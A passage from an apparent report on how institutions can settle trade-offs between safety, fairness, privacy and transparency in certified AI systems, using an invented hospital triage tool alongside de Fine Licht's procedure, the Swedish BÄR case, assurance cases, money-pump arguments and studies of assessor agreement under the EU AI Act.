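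The vote is the weaker part of the proposal. With only two options left, majority voting can't produce a cycle. But future emergency patients may greatly outnumber the people whose records trained the model, and could outvote them every time. Deliberation may make voters less selfish, but a limit on the attacker's advantage, set before the vote, protects the smaller group more reliably.

### De Fine Licht's procedure

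De Fine Licht turns this approach into a procedure for public institutions, with three phases:

1. **Classify the conflict.** The institution defines each value, chooses measures for it, and asks whether it is fundamental or derivative. A derivative value matters because it serves some other value.
2. **Resolve conflicts between derivative values.** The institution eliminates inferior systems using dominance, supervaluation and maximality, and looks for technical changes that would ease the conflict.
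3. **Settle conflicts between fundamental values.** Stakeholders deliberate and vote, and the institution then provides for appeals, regular reviews and enforcement.

The first phase can change the problem considerably. If B's clear records matter only because they help reviewers find and fix faults, transparency is derivative and serves safety. The hospital can then try to estimate how many missed patients the records would prevent, and compare that number with the ten extra patients B misses. But de Fine Licht holds that some transparency is fundamental, because the public is owed reasons for high-stakes decisions. On that view, clear records would matter even if they prevented no missed patients. People who disagree about A and B may actually disagree about whether transparency is derivative or fundamental, and the procedure includes no test for settling that.

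The third phase has six conditions, which de Fine Licht chose because theories of fair procedure largely agree on them:

- **Publicity:** everyone can see the decision and the reasons for it.
- **Relevance:** arguments rest on evidence and on principles that all sides have reason to accept, and self-interest alone doesn't count.
- **Inclusion:** everyone affected can take part, and the institution seeks out groups that others usually leave out.
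- **Fair cooperation:** participants treat one another with respect, and those new to AI or to this kind of debate get training and support.
- **Appeal and revision:** people can challenge the decision, and the institution can change it when new evidence or arguments appear.
- **Enforcement:** some body makes sure that the institution keeps to the other five.

These conditions draw on John Rawls's idea of pure procedural justice, in which an outcome is just because a fair procedure produced it. A fair bet is the standard example, since no distribution of the winnings is right in advance. Triage is different, because some outcomes would be wrong however people reached them. A fair meeting that chose D would still have chosen a tool that A dominates. De Fine Licht's procedure avoids this by eliminating inferior systems before the vote. De Fine Licht is less convincing in suggesting that a just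 procedure is likely to yield trustworthy AI, because a fair vote can make the choice of B legitimate without reducing the number of patients B misses.

### The Swedish employment service

De Fine Licht applies the procedure to BÄR, a tool that the Swedish Public Employment Service introduced to decide how much help jobseekers should get. A neural network estimates each person's chance of finding work. The tool then sorts people into those who need little support, those suited to a programme called Prepare and Match, and those who need more intensive help. Caseworkers formally make the decision, but their instructions leave them little room to overrule the tool.

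| Model | Accuracy | Can people follow its reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 57% | – |
| Linear model | 66% | Yes |
| Neural network (used in BÄR) | 68% | Only through separate explanations |
| Decision tree with six linear models | 74% | Yes |

The neural network is two percentage points more accurate than the linear model, which could mean 2,000 more correct predictions in every 100,000. The service makes hundreds of thousands of these decisions a year. But Swedish authorities must justify decisions about individuals by referring to the applicable rules, so de Fine Licht treats the conflict as one between fundamental values. The service tried to explain the network's predictions with a tool called LIME, but the same prediction could produce different explanations. The explanations also always listed the length of unemployment first, although its importance varied from case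 to case.

Comparing only the neural network and the linear model, de Fine Licht finds that neither dominates, because the network is more accurate on every interpretation of accuracy and the linear model is better on every interpretation of legal justification. De Fine Licht suggests that maximality might favour the linear model once legality and democracy count too, because two points of accuracy are not enough to compensate, but adds that this is not clear-cut. Maximality alone can't support even this tentative suggestion, because deciding that two points are too few means weighing accuracy against legality, which the elimination step was supposed to avoid.

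The 74% model is more accurate than the neural network and easier to interpret, so it dominates the network on these two requirements. The service had tested this model itself. The search for technical alternatives was therefore the most useful step in the procedure, and an institution should finish that search before it asks anyone to deliberate about a trade-off.

De Fine Licht nevertheless raises a possible reason to keep the neural network. The Swedish government had told agencies to adopt AI, and simpler models might not count as AI. This is a poor reason to give jobseekers a less accurate tool that is harder to question. Elsewhere, de Fine Licht says that applying the procedure properly might have favoured the 74% model, though the result would depend on the deliberation.

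The service still has to decide whether eight more points of accuracy justify using a tree of six linear models, which may be harder to explain than a single one. It also has to choose which measures of fairness to satisfy, because it can't satisfy all of them when some groups find work more often than others. Finally, it has to decide how uncertain a prediction must be before a person reviews the case.

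De Fine Licht proposes a committee of jobseekers, caseworkers, researchers, technical and legal experts, unions and employers, with published minutes and public hearings. The proposal doesn't specify how many seats each group should have or which voting rule the committee should use, and either could determine the committee's decision. None of these arrangements existed when the service introduced BÄR, so the case illustrates how the procedure would work but doesn't test it. Including jobseekers may improve the predictions as well as the procedure, since Denmark's employment service found that jobseekers' own estimates of how long they would be unemployed predicted the outcome better than any other factor.

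### Who has standing to decide

The AI Act already gives standards bodies an official role. *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2024), written before the Act was final, sets out three ways these bodies could handle "hard normative questions", such as which trade-offs between competing interests are acceptable.

The standards bodies could answer the questions themselves. A standard for triage tools might set how many missed patients would justify a given gain in privacy, and every supplier would then face the same rule. But technical experts, many of them from industry, would be making a political decision. As Gornet and Maxwell point out, nobody had used CE marking to attest to compliance with fundamental rights before the AI Act. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inclusive AI governance* (2023), most experts identified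 prohibitive barriers to civil society participation, including the time required, the opacity of the process and the dominance of industry. Wider participation wouldn't guarantee an answer. The EU's expert group on AI had 52 members with mixed interests, and after nine months of work on its ethics guidelines it couldn't agree on any uses of AI to rule out.

Alternatively, standards bodies could defer to laws and other documents with more democratic authority. Laux and colleagues find that ISO, the international standards organisation, has usually done this. ISO's consumer committee wanted its planned standard on social responsibility, ISO 26000, to be usable for certification. An advisory group objected that ISO had no authority to set social obligations, and ISO published guidance that nobody may certify against. Deferring to existing law was also difficult, because the states involved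 disagreed about what the precautionary principle required.

ISO has been similarly cautious in its work on AI. Its report on bias doesn't define fairness. Another report suggests that an AI system should do no worse than the people it replaces, but doesn't specify on which measures. This omission matters for the triage tool, because A misses half as many urgent patients as the nurses do but its records are less clear than theirs. Organisations can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, but it lets each one define its own data quality requirements. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) reports that standards bodies have confined ethics and fundamental rights to non-binding technical reports, partly because they lack democratic legitimacy.

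Their caution is understandable, but if the standard leaves these questions open, the supplier usually answers them, and buyers may wrongly take the certificate as a sign of agreement. The draft European standard on risk management has this weakness because it lets the provider set acceptable risk levels.

Laux and colleagues prefer a third option, which they call "ethical disclosure by default". Standards would specify a minimum set of tests, documents and public reports, and local stakeholders would use them to decide. The material could include bias tests, explanations, descriptions of the training data and records of the provider's own ethical decisions. Hospitals, patients, civil society groups, courts and regulators could ask for it. They model this on how hospitals and universities already handle ethical dilemmas. The supplier of the triage tool would have to publish comparable figures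 for A and B, and the hospital and its patients would choose between them.

Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2024) would not leave the decision to the hospital either. In *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that standards organisations, notified bodies (the certifiers), providers and the organisations that deploy AI all lack the legitimacy, democratic control and competence to decide how far to limit fundamental rights. Legislatures and the highest courts normally make such decisions by asking whether a limit on a right serves the public interest, whereas a company weighs the right against its own profits. A position paper from the Weizenbaum Institute makes the related argument that the Act's reliance on private standards and conformity assessments risks constraining democratic oversight.

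Orwat and colleagues prefer legislation to court rulings, which can take years, depend on somebody suing, and may not carry over to other cases. No parliament will vote on A and B, but it could decide the more general question of whether a triage tool may miss more patients in return for clearer records, and set limits on that exchange. Somebody with a mandate from the legislature would then have to choose within those limits.

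### What people say they value

Surveys can show whether the people who now make these choices share the public's priorities. For *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022), Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues surveyed three groups in the United States: 743 people chosen to match the census, 755 crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, and 175 AI practitioners. After excluding people who failed more than one attention check, they analysed answers from 516, 607 and 140 respectively.

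Participants chose the five most important of 12 values. In the census-matched group, 76% included safety, and more than 60% included each of performance, privacy and accountability. Crowdworkers gave broadly similar answers. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often, and fairness, dignity, inclusiveness and solidarity more often. They also rated most values as less important than the public did.

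When values conflicted, all three groups tended to put safety before transparency, and a majority put privacy before both performance and fairness. The census-matched group was almost evenly split between performance and fairness. People favoured performance for a medical system but fairness for a bank's. Practitioners were more likely than the public to choose fairness over performance, but this difference was not statistically significant once Jakesch and colleagues allowed for factors such as politics and gender. About 52% of the practitioners described themselves as liberal-leaning, compared with 26% of the census-matched group.

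These results don't settle the choice between A and B, because putting safety before transparency favours A, while putting privacy before performance favours B. The questions also didn't specify how much of one requirement would be given up for how much of another. Someone who puts safety before transparency in general might still accept one more missed patient in exchange for clear reasons for every decision. The practitioner sample was small, and most of its members had answered an open call on Twitter, so it may not represent the profession.

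The survey is more useful as a warning about who sits on the panel. A panel of AI practitioners might give fairness more weight than the public would, and its members might not notice because their colleagues agree with them. Jakesch and colleagues don't think opinion research can replace ethical reasoning. They suggest that people who write guidelines could ask practitioners to justify a choice that goes against a widely held preference. A panel that chose B, for example, would have to explain why clearer records were worth the extra missed patients when most people put safety first.

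### The problem with local choice

If each hospital chooses for itself, the same certificate can stand for different levels of protection. An ambulance might take a patient to a hospital using the tool that misses 20 urgent patients per 10,000, or to one using the tool that misses 30. Orwat and colleagues object to this kind of fragmentation because everyone has the same fundamental rights. Some differences are justified, such as when nurses see every patient at one hospital but not at another. A difference that came from who happened to attend a meeting would be much harder to justify.

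Local choice also depends on local people being able to judge the evidence. A large teaching hospital may have a statistician who knows what a 6-point attacker's advantage means, but a small rural hospital probably doesn't, and one of the main purposes of certification is to spare it that work. Orwat and colleagues warn that organisations may misunderstand or ignore what providers tell them about residual risks, and unknowingly pass those risks on to the people affected. The organisations could also be sued over risks they never understood. Laux and colleagues see a similar danger when standards leave hard questions unanswered, because front-line staff who had little influence over the design can be blamed for a failure. Disclosure would inform those staff better without giving them more time or expertise.

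Privacy creates a further problem because the people who lose it may live far from the hospital making the choice. Suppose the supplier trained A and B on the same patient records from another city. If even one hospital adopts A, an attacker who gains access to it has A's 6-point advantage against those patients. Other hospitals can't protect them by choosing B, so B's better privacy is no longer much of a reason to choose it. Each hospital could deliberate fairly with its own patients and still leave out the people most at risk.

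A public health authority is therefore better placed than a single hospital to make the main choice. It can include former patients from every region, pay for expert advice once, and answer to elected politicians. It could decide whether A's privacy loss is acceptable anywhere and, if so, recommend A where the tool works alone and B where a nurse sees every patient. A hospital could depart from the recommendation if it gave a reason specific to its patients. The certifier would confirm that both versions meet the minimum levels and that the figures given to the authority are correct.

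## Recording the decision and keeping later decisions consistent

Suppose a public health authority chooses B over A for hospitals where a nurse sees every patient. Two years later, the supplier offers another version, a patients' group asks why the authority accepted more missed emergencies, and most of the people who made the choice have left. Their successors need to know the reasons for choosing B, which a certificate or a total score doesn't record.

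### A specimen record

A short record of the choice might look like this. The whole example is invented, including the dates, the vote and the supplier's search. Each set of four figures gives missed urgent cases per 10,000, the fairness gap, the attacker's advantage and the percentage of decisions a reviewer can reconstruct.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| **Decision** | B, for hospitals where a nurse sees every patient. |
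| **Versions considered** | A (20, 4, 6, 60), B (30, 3, 4, 95), C (32, 6, 1, 60), D (32, 6, 6, 20) and present practice, N (40, 5, 0, 90). A, B and C dominate D. C exceeds the fairness limit. |
| **Evidence of a conflict** | By 2 March 2026 the supplier had tried 14 other designs. None missed fewer than 30 patients with at least 90% of decisions reconstructable. No proof rules out a better design. |
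| **Minimum levels** | At most 35 missed cases, a gap of 5 points and an advantage of 6 points; at least 50% reconstructable. Fixed on 12 January 2026, eight weeks before the authority saw any results. |
| **Weights** | Safety 0.3 to 0.5, the rest shared equally. Scales run from 32 to 20 missed cases, 6 to 3 points, 6 to 1 points and 60% to 95%, and stay the same for later versions. A scores higher if safety's weight is above 0.41, B if it is below. |
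| **Reason for the choice** | The weights leave A and B unranked. Nurses who can see the tool's reasons are better able to overrule it, and the authority commits itself to triage decisions that staff and patients can question. |
| **Dissent** | Three of eleven members preferred A, because B misses 50 more urgent patients a year in a hospital with 50,000 emergency patients. |
| **Grounds for reopening** | A trial finds that, after nurses' corrections, B leaves at least 5 more urgent patients per 10,000 waiting than A; a new attack gains more than 6 points; nurses stop seeing every patient; or a version that dominates B becomes available. |

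The authority keeps the figures for the versions it rejected because a later panel may have to compare a new version with them. It records the ends of the scales because the same weights would imply different exchange rates on other scales. It also avoids writing that B is better than A, because a later panel could take that as a finding about how many missed patients to accept in exchange for clear records. The authority had only chosen between two versions that it couldn't rank.

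Dissent is more useful if it comes with a way to test it. Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a doubt that would undermine an argument. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard form for describing and managing defeaters, because engineers now describe them inconsistently and reviewers find them hard to check. In the specimen, the case for B assumes that nurses will catch more of the tool's mistakes if they can see its reasons, but they might catch just as many of A's mistakes by looking at the patient. A card for this doubt could name the assumption, the evidence on each side and the trial that would settle it.

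A record can also be too long. In *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022), Porter, Habli and colleagues want developers to keep track of why they made each decision and what they changed. They judge this information by the philosopher Paul Grice's four rules for conversation, which require it to be true, relevant, clear and of the right amount. They warn that a developer can distract from its real intentions by providing too much information, but admit that nobody has worked out how to determine the right amount.

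### Arguing for a trade-off in an assurance case

The specimen lists reasons without showing how the evidence supports them. Engineers show this with an assurance case, a structured argument from evidence to a claim about a system in a particular use. The British nuclear industry adopted assurance cases for safety in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957. The regulator set goals, and the operators had to argue that they had met those goals.

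An assurance case starts with a main claim, such as "B is acceptable for triage in hospitals where a nurse sees every patient". The writer divides it into smaller claims, explains why those claims together would support it, and keeps dividing until a piece of evidence, such as a test report, can support each one directly. Definitions and assumptions appear beside the claims that depend on them. A critic can then object to a particular step instead of the whole conclusion.

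Porter and colleagues extend this method from safety to ethics. Under their template, PRAISE, a system is ethically acceptable if the people it affects could not reasonably reject the decision to use it. For each affected group, Porter and colleagues ask what benefits the system brings, what risks remain, and how far it limits people's control over their own lives. They enter the answers in three tables and then argue in three steps that the overall distribution is fair.

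**Nobody should bear only risk.** Suppose the supplier trained B on patient records from another city whose hospitals don't use the tool. Those patients lose some privacy and gain nothing. Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that nobody should deploy a system if such an imbalance can't be corrected, so B would fail until the supplier compensated those patients or offered their hospitals the tool. A would fail for the same reason. A weighted sum wouldn't reveal this problem, because it adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them.

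**The system should not entrench existing inequality.** With the group sizes used earlier, 750 urgent patients in one group and 250 in the other, the missed-case rates are:

| | Larger group | Smaller group | Gap | Smaller group's rate as a multiple of the larger group's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **N** | 2.75% | 7.75% | 5 points | 2.8 |
| **A** | 1% | 5% | 4 points | 5.0 |
| **B** | 2.25% | 5.25% | 3 points | 2.3 |

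Both versions serve both groups better than the nurses do. But version A narrows the inequality between the groups if the assessor measures it as the difference between their rates, and widens it if the assessor uses the ratio. Someone arguing for A could report only the first result without saying anything false, so the case should include both results.

Porter and colleagues propose that experts and affected groups, or representatives they trust, use reflective equilibrium, a method associated with John Rawls, to agree on the remaining trade-offs. The participants move back and forth between their judgments about the case, ethical principles, and technical, legal and financial facts. They propose changes to the system or its use until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. In an example about self-driving taxis, the changes include publishing air-quality figures and retraining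 human drivers. Porter and colleagues suggest that an independent person, such as an ethicist, attend so that the most powerful participants don't dominate.

These steps test whether a single system is acceptable, not which of two is better. An emergency patient might reasonably reject B because A misses fewer people, and a patient who wants an explanation might reasonably reject A because B has clearer records. If both objections succeed, the hospital keeps N, which misses more people than either A or B. If both fail, A and B are both acceptable, and the hospital still has to choose between them.

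Adopting the template also means taking a position on whether transparency matters for its own sake. Porter and colleagues treat it as important only because it supports the other principles, so B's clear records count only to the extent that they help nurses catch mistakes or help patients challenge decisions. An assessor who doesn't notice this will weaken the case for B by adopting PRAISE. De Fine Licht holds that some transparency does matter for its own sake, and anyone who agrees would have to add it to the template as a separate principle.

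*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) places this ethical argument above the engineering ones. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". Arguments about the AI model support an argument about the whole system, including its users and surroundings, which in turn supports the ethical argument. Trade-offs belong in the ethical argument, so that engineers don't make a system safer by unjustifiably sacrificing fairness or human autonomy. For the triage tool, this structure would link the authority's reason for choosing B to a system requirement that nurses see the tool's reasons in time to act. That requirement would then be linked to a model requirement that the reasons be short enough to read. If a software update made the reasons longer, the engineers could follow these links upwards and see that the change threatened the authority's reason for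 choosing B.

### Confirmation bias

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) raises the concern that developers who write safety cases for their own systems will try to demonstrate safety instead of judging it impartially. Confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs, makes this worse. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that safety cases can turn into paperwork that does little for safety, as a review found after a British Nimrod military aircraft was lost in Afghanistan in 2006. They also report critics' complaint that there is little robust evidence that safety cases are an effective way to regulate.

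Arguments about ethical trade-offs are especially prone to this bias because the writer has more freedom to choose the measure. A writer who favours B can mislead readers with accurate figures by citing its 3-point gap and leaving out that B serves both groups worse than A does.

Several remedies make someone responsible for the opposing argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* compares the developer to a defence lawyer, whose one-sidedness does no harm if the prosecutor is equally one-sided. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends searching systematically for defeaters, recording the results in the case, and writing "countercases" that argue for the opposite conclusion. It notes that outside reviewers are a good defence against bias but usually arrive late and only occasionally. According to *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), the search for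 defeaters can itself suffer from confirmation bias and depend on the reviewers' expertise if it isn't systematic.

For a choice between A and B, someone should write the best case for A from the same evidence, in addition to a countercase to "B is acceptable". If readers find the cases for A and B equally convincing, that supports the authority's statement that it couldn't rank the two versions. Both writers need the same access to the supplier's data, because a critic who sees only the published summary can't discover what the supplier left out.

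### When one version replaces another

Even if every decision has a good record, a series of decisions can leave a hospital with a worse tool than it started with. A range of weights allows this, just as the coin tosses between A+, B and A did. Suppose hospitals first use A, and the authority then replaces it with B. Later the supplier offers A−, which is cheaper to run. It misses 22 urgent patients per 10,000 and otherwise matches A. On the scales in the specimen, the totals are:

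| Safety's weight | A | B | A− |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 45.6 | **61.0** | 40.6 |
| 0.4 | 53.3 | **54.7** | 46.7 |
| 0.5 | **61.1** | 48.3 | 52.8 |

B beats A at 0.3 and 0.4, so the panel may replace A with B. A− beats B at 0.5, so the panel may then replace B with A−. But A dominates A−. After both replacements, a hospital with 50,000 emergency patients a year misses ten more urgent patients a year than it did with A, and has gained nothing on fairness, privacy or transparency.

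No single weight for safety supports both replacements, because B beats A only if the weight is below about 0.41, and A− beats B only if it is above about 0.46. A panel that reviewed the first decision would notice that it was now relying on weights it had set aside.

Medical software can decline in a similar way through small updates. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated a regulator that accepts an update if it improves either sensitivity (the share of ill patients the software identifies) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) and worsens the other by no more than 5 points. Each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, alternating between them, so every two updates lowered both by 1.25 points. Both measures declined substantially when the regulator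 compared each update only with the latest approved version. Policies that compared each update with every version approved so far limited the decline.

The stricter policies did worse in another simulation, in which updates went through periods of improvement and decline. Checking only the latest version gave the best average performance there, because it required less evidence to approve an update. Feng and colleagues also assumed that the patient population stayed the same. If it changes, an old version's figures may no longer be a fair standard, and the assessor should test that version again.

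### Money pumps

Some philosophers use sequences like A, B, A− to argue that it is irrational to leave any options unranked. Their argument relies on a money pump, a series of offers that leads someone to pay for what they could have kept for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) accepts that the simple sequence does not force anyone to lose, since a person who has swapped A for B may keep B. Gustafsson therefore constructs a series in which a cautious person has to accept the loss.

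Let A−− miss 23 patients and otherwise match A, and let B− miss 31 and otherwise match B. With safety weights from 0.3 to 0.5, A−− and B are unranked, as are A and B−. The certifier starts with A and knows all four offers in advance:

1. Take A−, or go on to offer 2.
2. Take A−−, or go on to offer 3.
3. Take B, or go on to offer 4.
4. Take B−, or keep A.

The certifier reasons backwards from offer 4, where either choice is permissible. Refusing offer 3 could therefore lead to B−, which is worse than B, and couldn't lead to anything better than B, so the certifier would take B. Offer 2 is then a choice between A−− and B, and again either is permissible. Refusing offer 1 could therefore lead to A−−, which is worse than A−, and couldn't lead to anything better than A−. So the certifier takes A− at once, although refusing every offer would have kept A. Gustafsson concludes that, for any two options,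 a rational person must either prefer one or be indifferent between them.

*There are no coherence theorems* points out that such conclusions aren't theorems, because they depend on substantive assumptions, and argues that a crucial one is probably false. An obvious candidate for that assumption is what Gustafsson calls decision-tree separability, the principle that only the options still open should affect a choice. Suppose instead that the certifier never takes something worse than an option it has already turned down. It would then refuse B− at offer 4, because it had turned down B, and A−− at offer 2, because it had turned down A−. Going on from offer 1 could now lead only to A or B, neither of which is worse than A−, so nothing forces the certifier to take A−.

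Other philosophers also let past choices affect later ones. On Chang's view, committing to B creates a reason to stay with it. Andreou warns that choices can add up to a bad result, which suggests judging each one as part of a series. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for John Broome, a person may reverse an earlier choice but must then repudiate it. Broome calls endorsing both choices at once "a puzzling condition". A panel that replaced B with A− would therefore have to explain what was wrong with choosing B, or what had changed since.

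Gustafsson objects that an option no longer available is a sunk cost. If A is gone, the fact that it was better than A− is no reason to refuse A− now. This objection is strong when a person is choosing for themselves. But an authority has further reasons to consider its past decisions, because hospitals have relied on them to train staff and suppliers are entitled to equal treatment in similar cases.

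### A rule for replacements

The authority can avoid most of this dispute, because software can remain available after a hospital stops using it. If the supplier can still provide A, then A is a current option, and choosing A− would be a mistake even under Gustafsson's principle. This supports a rule against certifying a version when one certified earlier dominates it and is still available.

A supplier could evade the rule by withdrawing A just before submitting A−. The authority should therefore require suppliers to keep certified versions available for a fixed period, unless they have a good reason to withdraw one, such as a security flaw they can't fix. If A is no longer available, the panel should compare A− with B and N, because refusing A− for being worse than A wouldn't make A available again.

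The rule must also account for measurement error. In a test of 10,000 patients, a difference between 20 and 22 missed cases could easily be due to chance. Running both versions on the same stored cases helps, because the assessor can examine the patients on whom the versions disagree.

A supplier could also make a trivial improvement to a worse version. If A− reduced the attacker's advantage from 6 points to 5.9, A would no longer dominate A−, but A would still have the higher total at every safety weight from 0.3 to 0.5. The authority can prevent this by refusing any version that has a lower total than an earlier, available version at every weight in the recorded range.

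### Precedent

A recorded choice can also guide decisions about other products. The authority accepted ten more missed patients per 10,000 for B's three advantages, so it should normally accept eight more for the same advantages in a tool with the same intended use and otherwise similar figures. The precedent wouldn't settle a case with twelve more. It also wouldn't apply to a tool that sorts patients on its own, since the authority chose B partly because nurses would correct its mistakes.

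Treating the choice of B as a precedent also narrows the range of safety weights to those below 0.41, the only ones at which B beats A. B also beats A− at all of these weights. The authority adopted them so that suppliers would know what to expect and later panels wouldn't undo one another's work, not because it had discovered that they were correct.

Following precedent can give the first case too much influence. An authority with different members might have chosen A and set the opposite precedent. The authority should be able to overrule a precedent, provided it gives its reasons and applies the new approach to everyone from then on.

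### How often assessors agree

Precedents are of little use if assessors read the same evidence differently. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025) measured this for the AI Act in *AIReg-Bench*. They used a language model to write 120 extracts from the technical documentation of fictional high-risk systems, such as emergency dispatch and credit scoring, with each extract concerning one article of the Act. Three people from a group of six with legal training rated each extract from 1 to 5 for how likely the system was to comply.

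Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Marino and colleagues call this moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two raters, one consistently strict and the other consistently lenient. Without them, alpha rose to 0.786. The widest split was over a credit-scoring system under Article 9, which requires an "appropriate balance" and "acceptable" residual risk. Two raters gave the system a 5 and the third gave it a 1.

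Real certification could produce less disagreement, because a notified body has experienced staff and can question the supplier, while the raters included students and saw only short extracts. But it could also produce more, because the raters judged one article at a time and never had to weigh a gain on one requirement against a loss on another.

Agreement was much lower when three experts rated the same AI responses on mental health. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), only about 27% of the variation in ratings reflected real differences between the responses, and the experts disagreed most on the items with the highest stakes. On boundaries and ethical disclaimers, agreement was worse than chance (alpha = −0.203). The experts disagreed because their different clinical approaches gave them different views of what such a system should do at all, not because they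 were careless.

Automated tools haven't solved the problem. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 online tools that claim to assess compliance, and ran eight of them on the same six scenarios. The results were inconsistent and irreproducible, and the paper warns that relying on the tools could create a false sense of compliance. Language models did better in Marino and colleagues' test. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the median expert rating on all but 7 of the 120 extracts. But a model that reproduces the median doesn't show how much the experts disagreed, as they did in the credit-scoring case, where the median was 5.

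Certification bodies can reduce some disagreement by having every assessor judge the same calibration cases before starting real work. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes such a procedure for rating AI responses. Several experts judge the same items without seeing one another's answers. If agreement falls below a set level, senior experts look for ambiguities in the standards and rewrite them. This should work well if assessors disagree because "missed urgent case" can be read in two ways, but it won't work if they understand the standard the same way and disagree about how much privacy matters.

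A set of calibration cases for triage tools should therefore include several kinds of comparison. Every assessor should reject D, because A dominates it, and should rank both A and B above C and N if they accept the recorded weights. An assessor who gets these wrong needs more training. Assessors may still disagree over A and B, because the recorded weights allow either answer. Training them until they all chose B would hide a decision that the authority should make openly.
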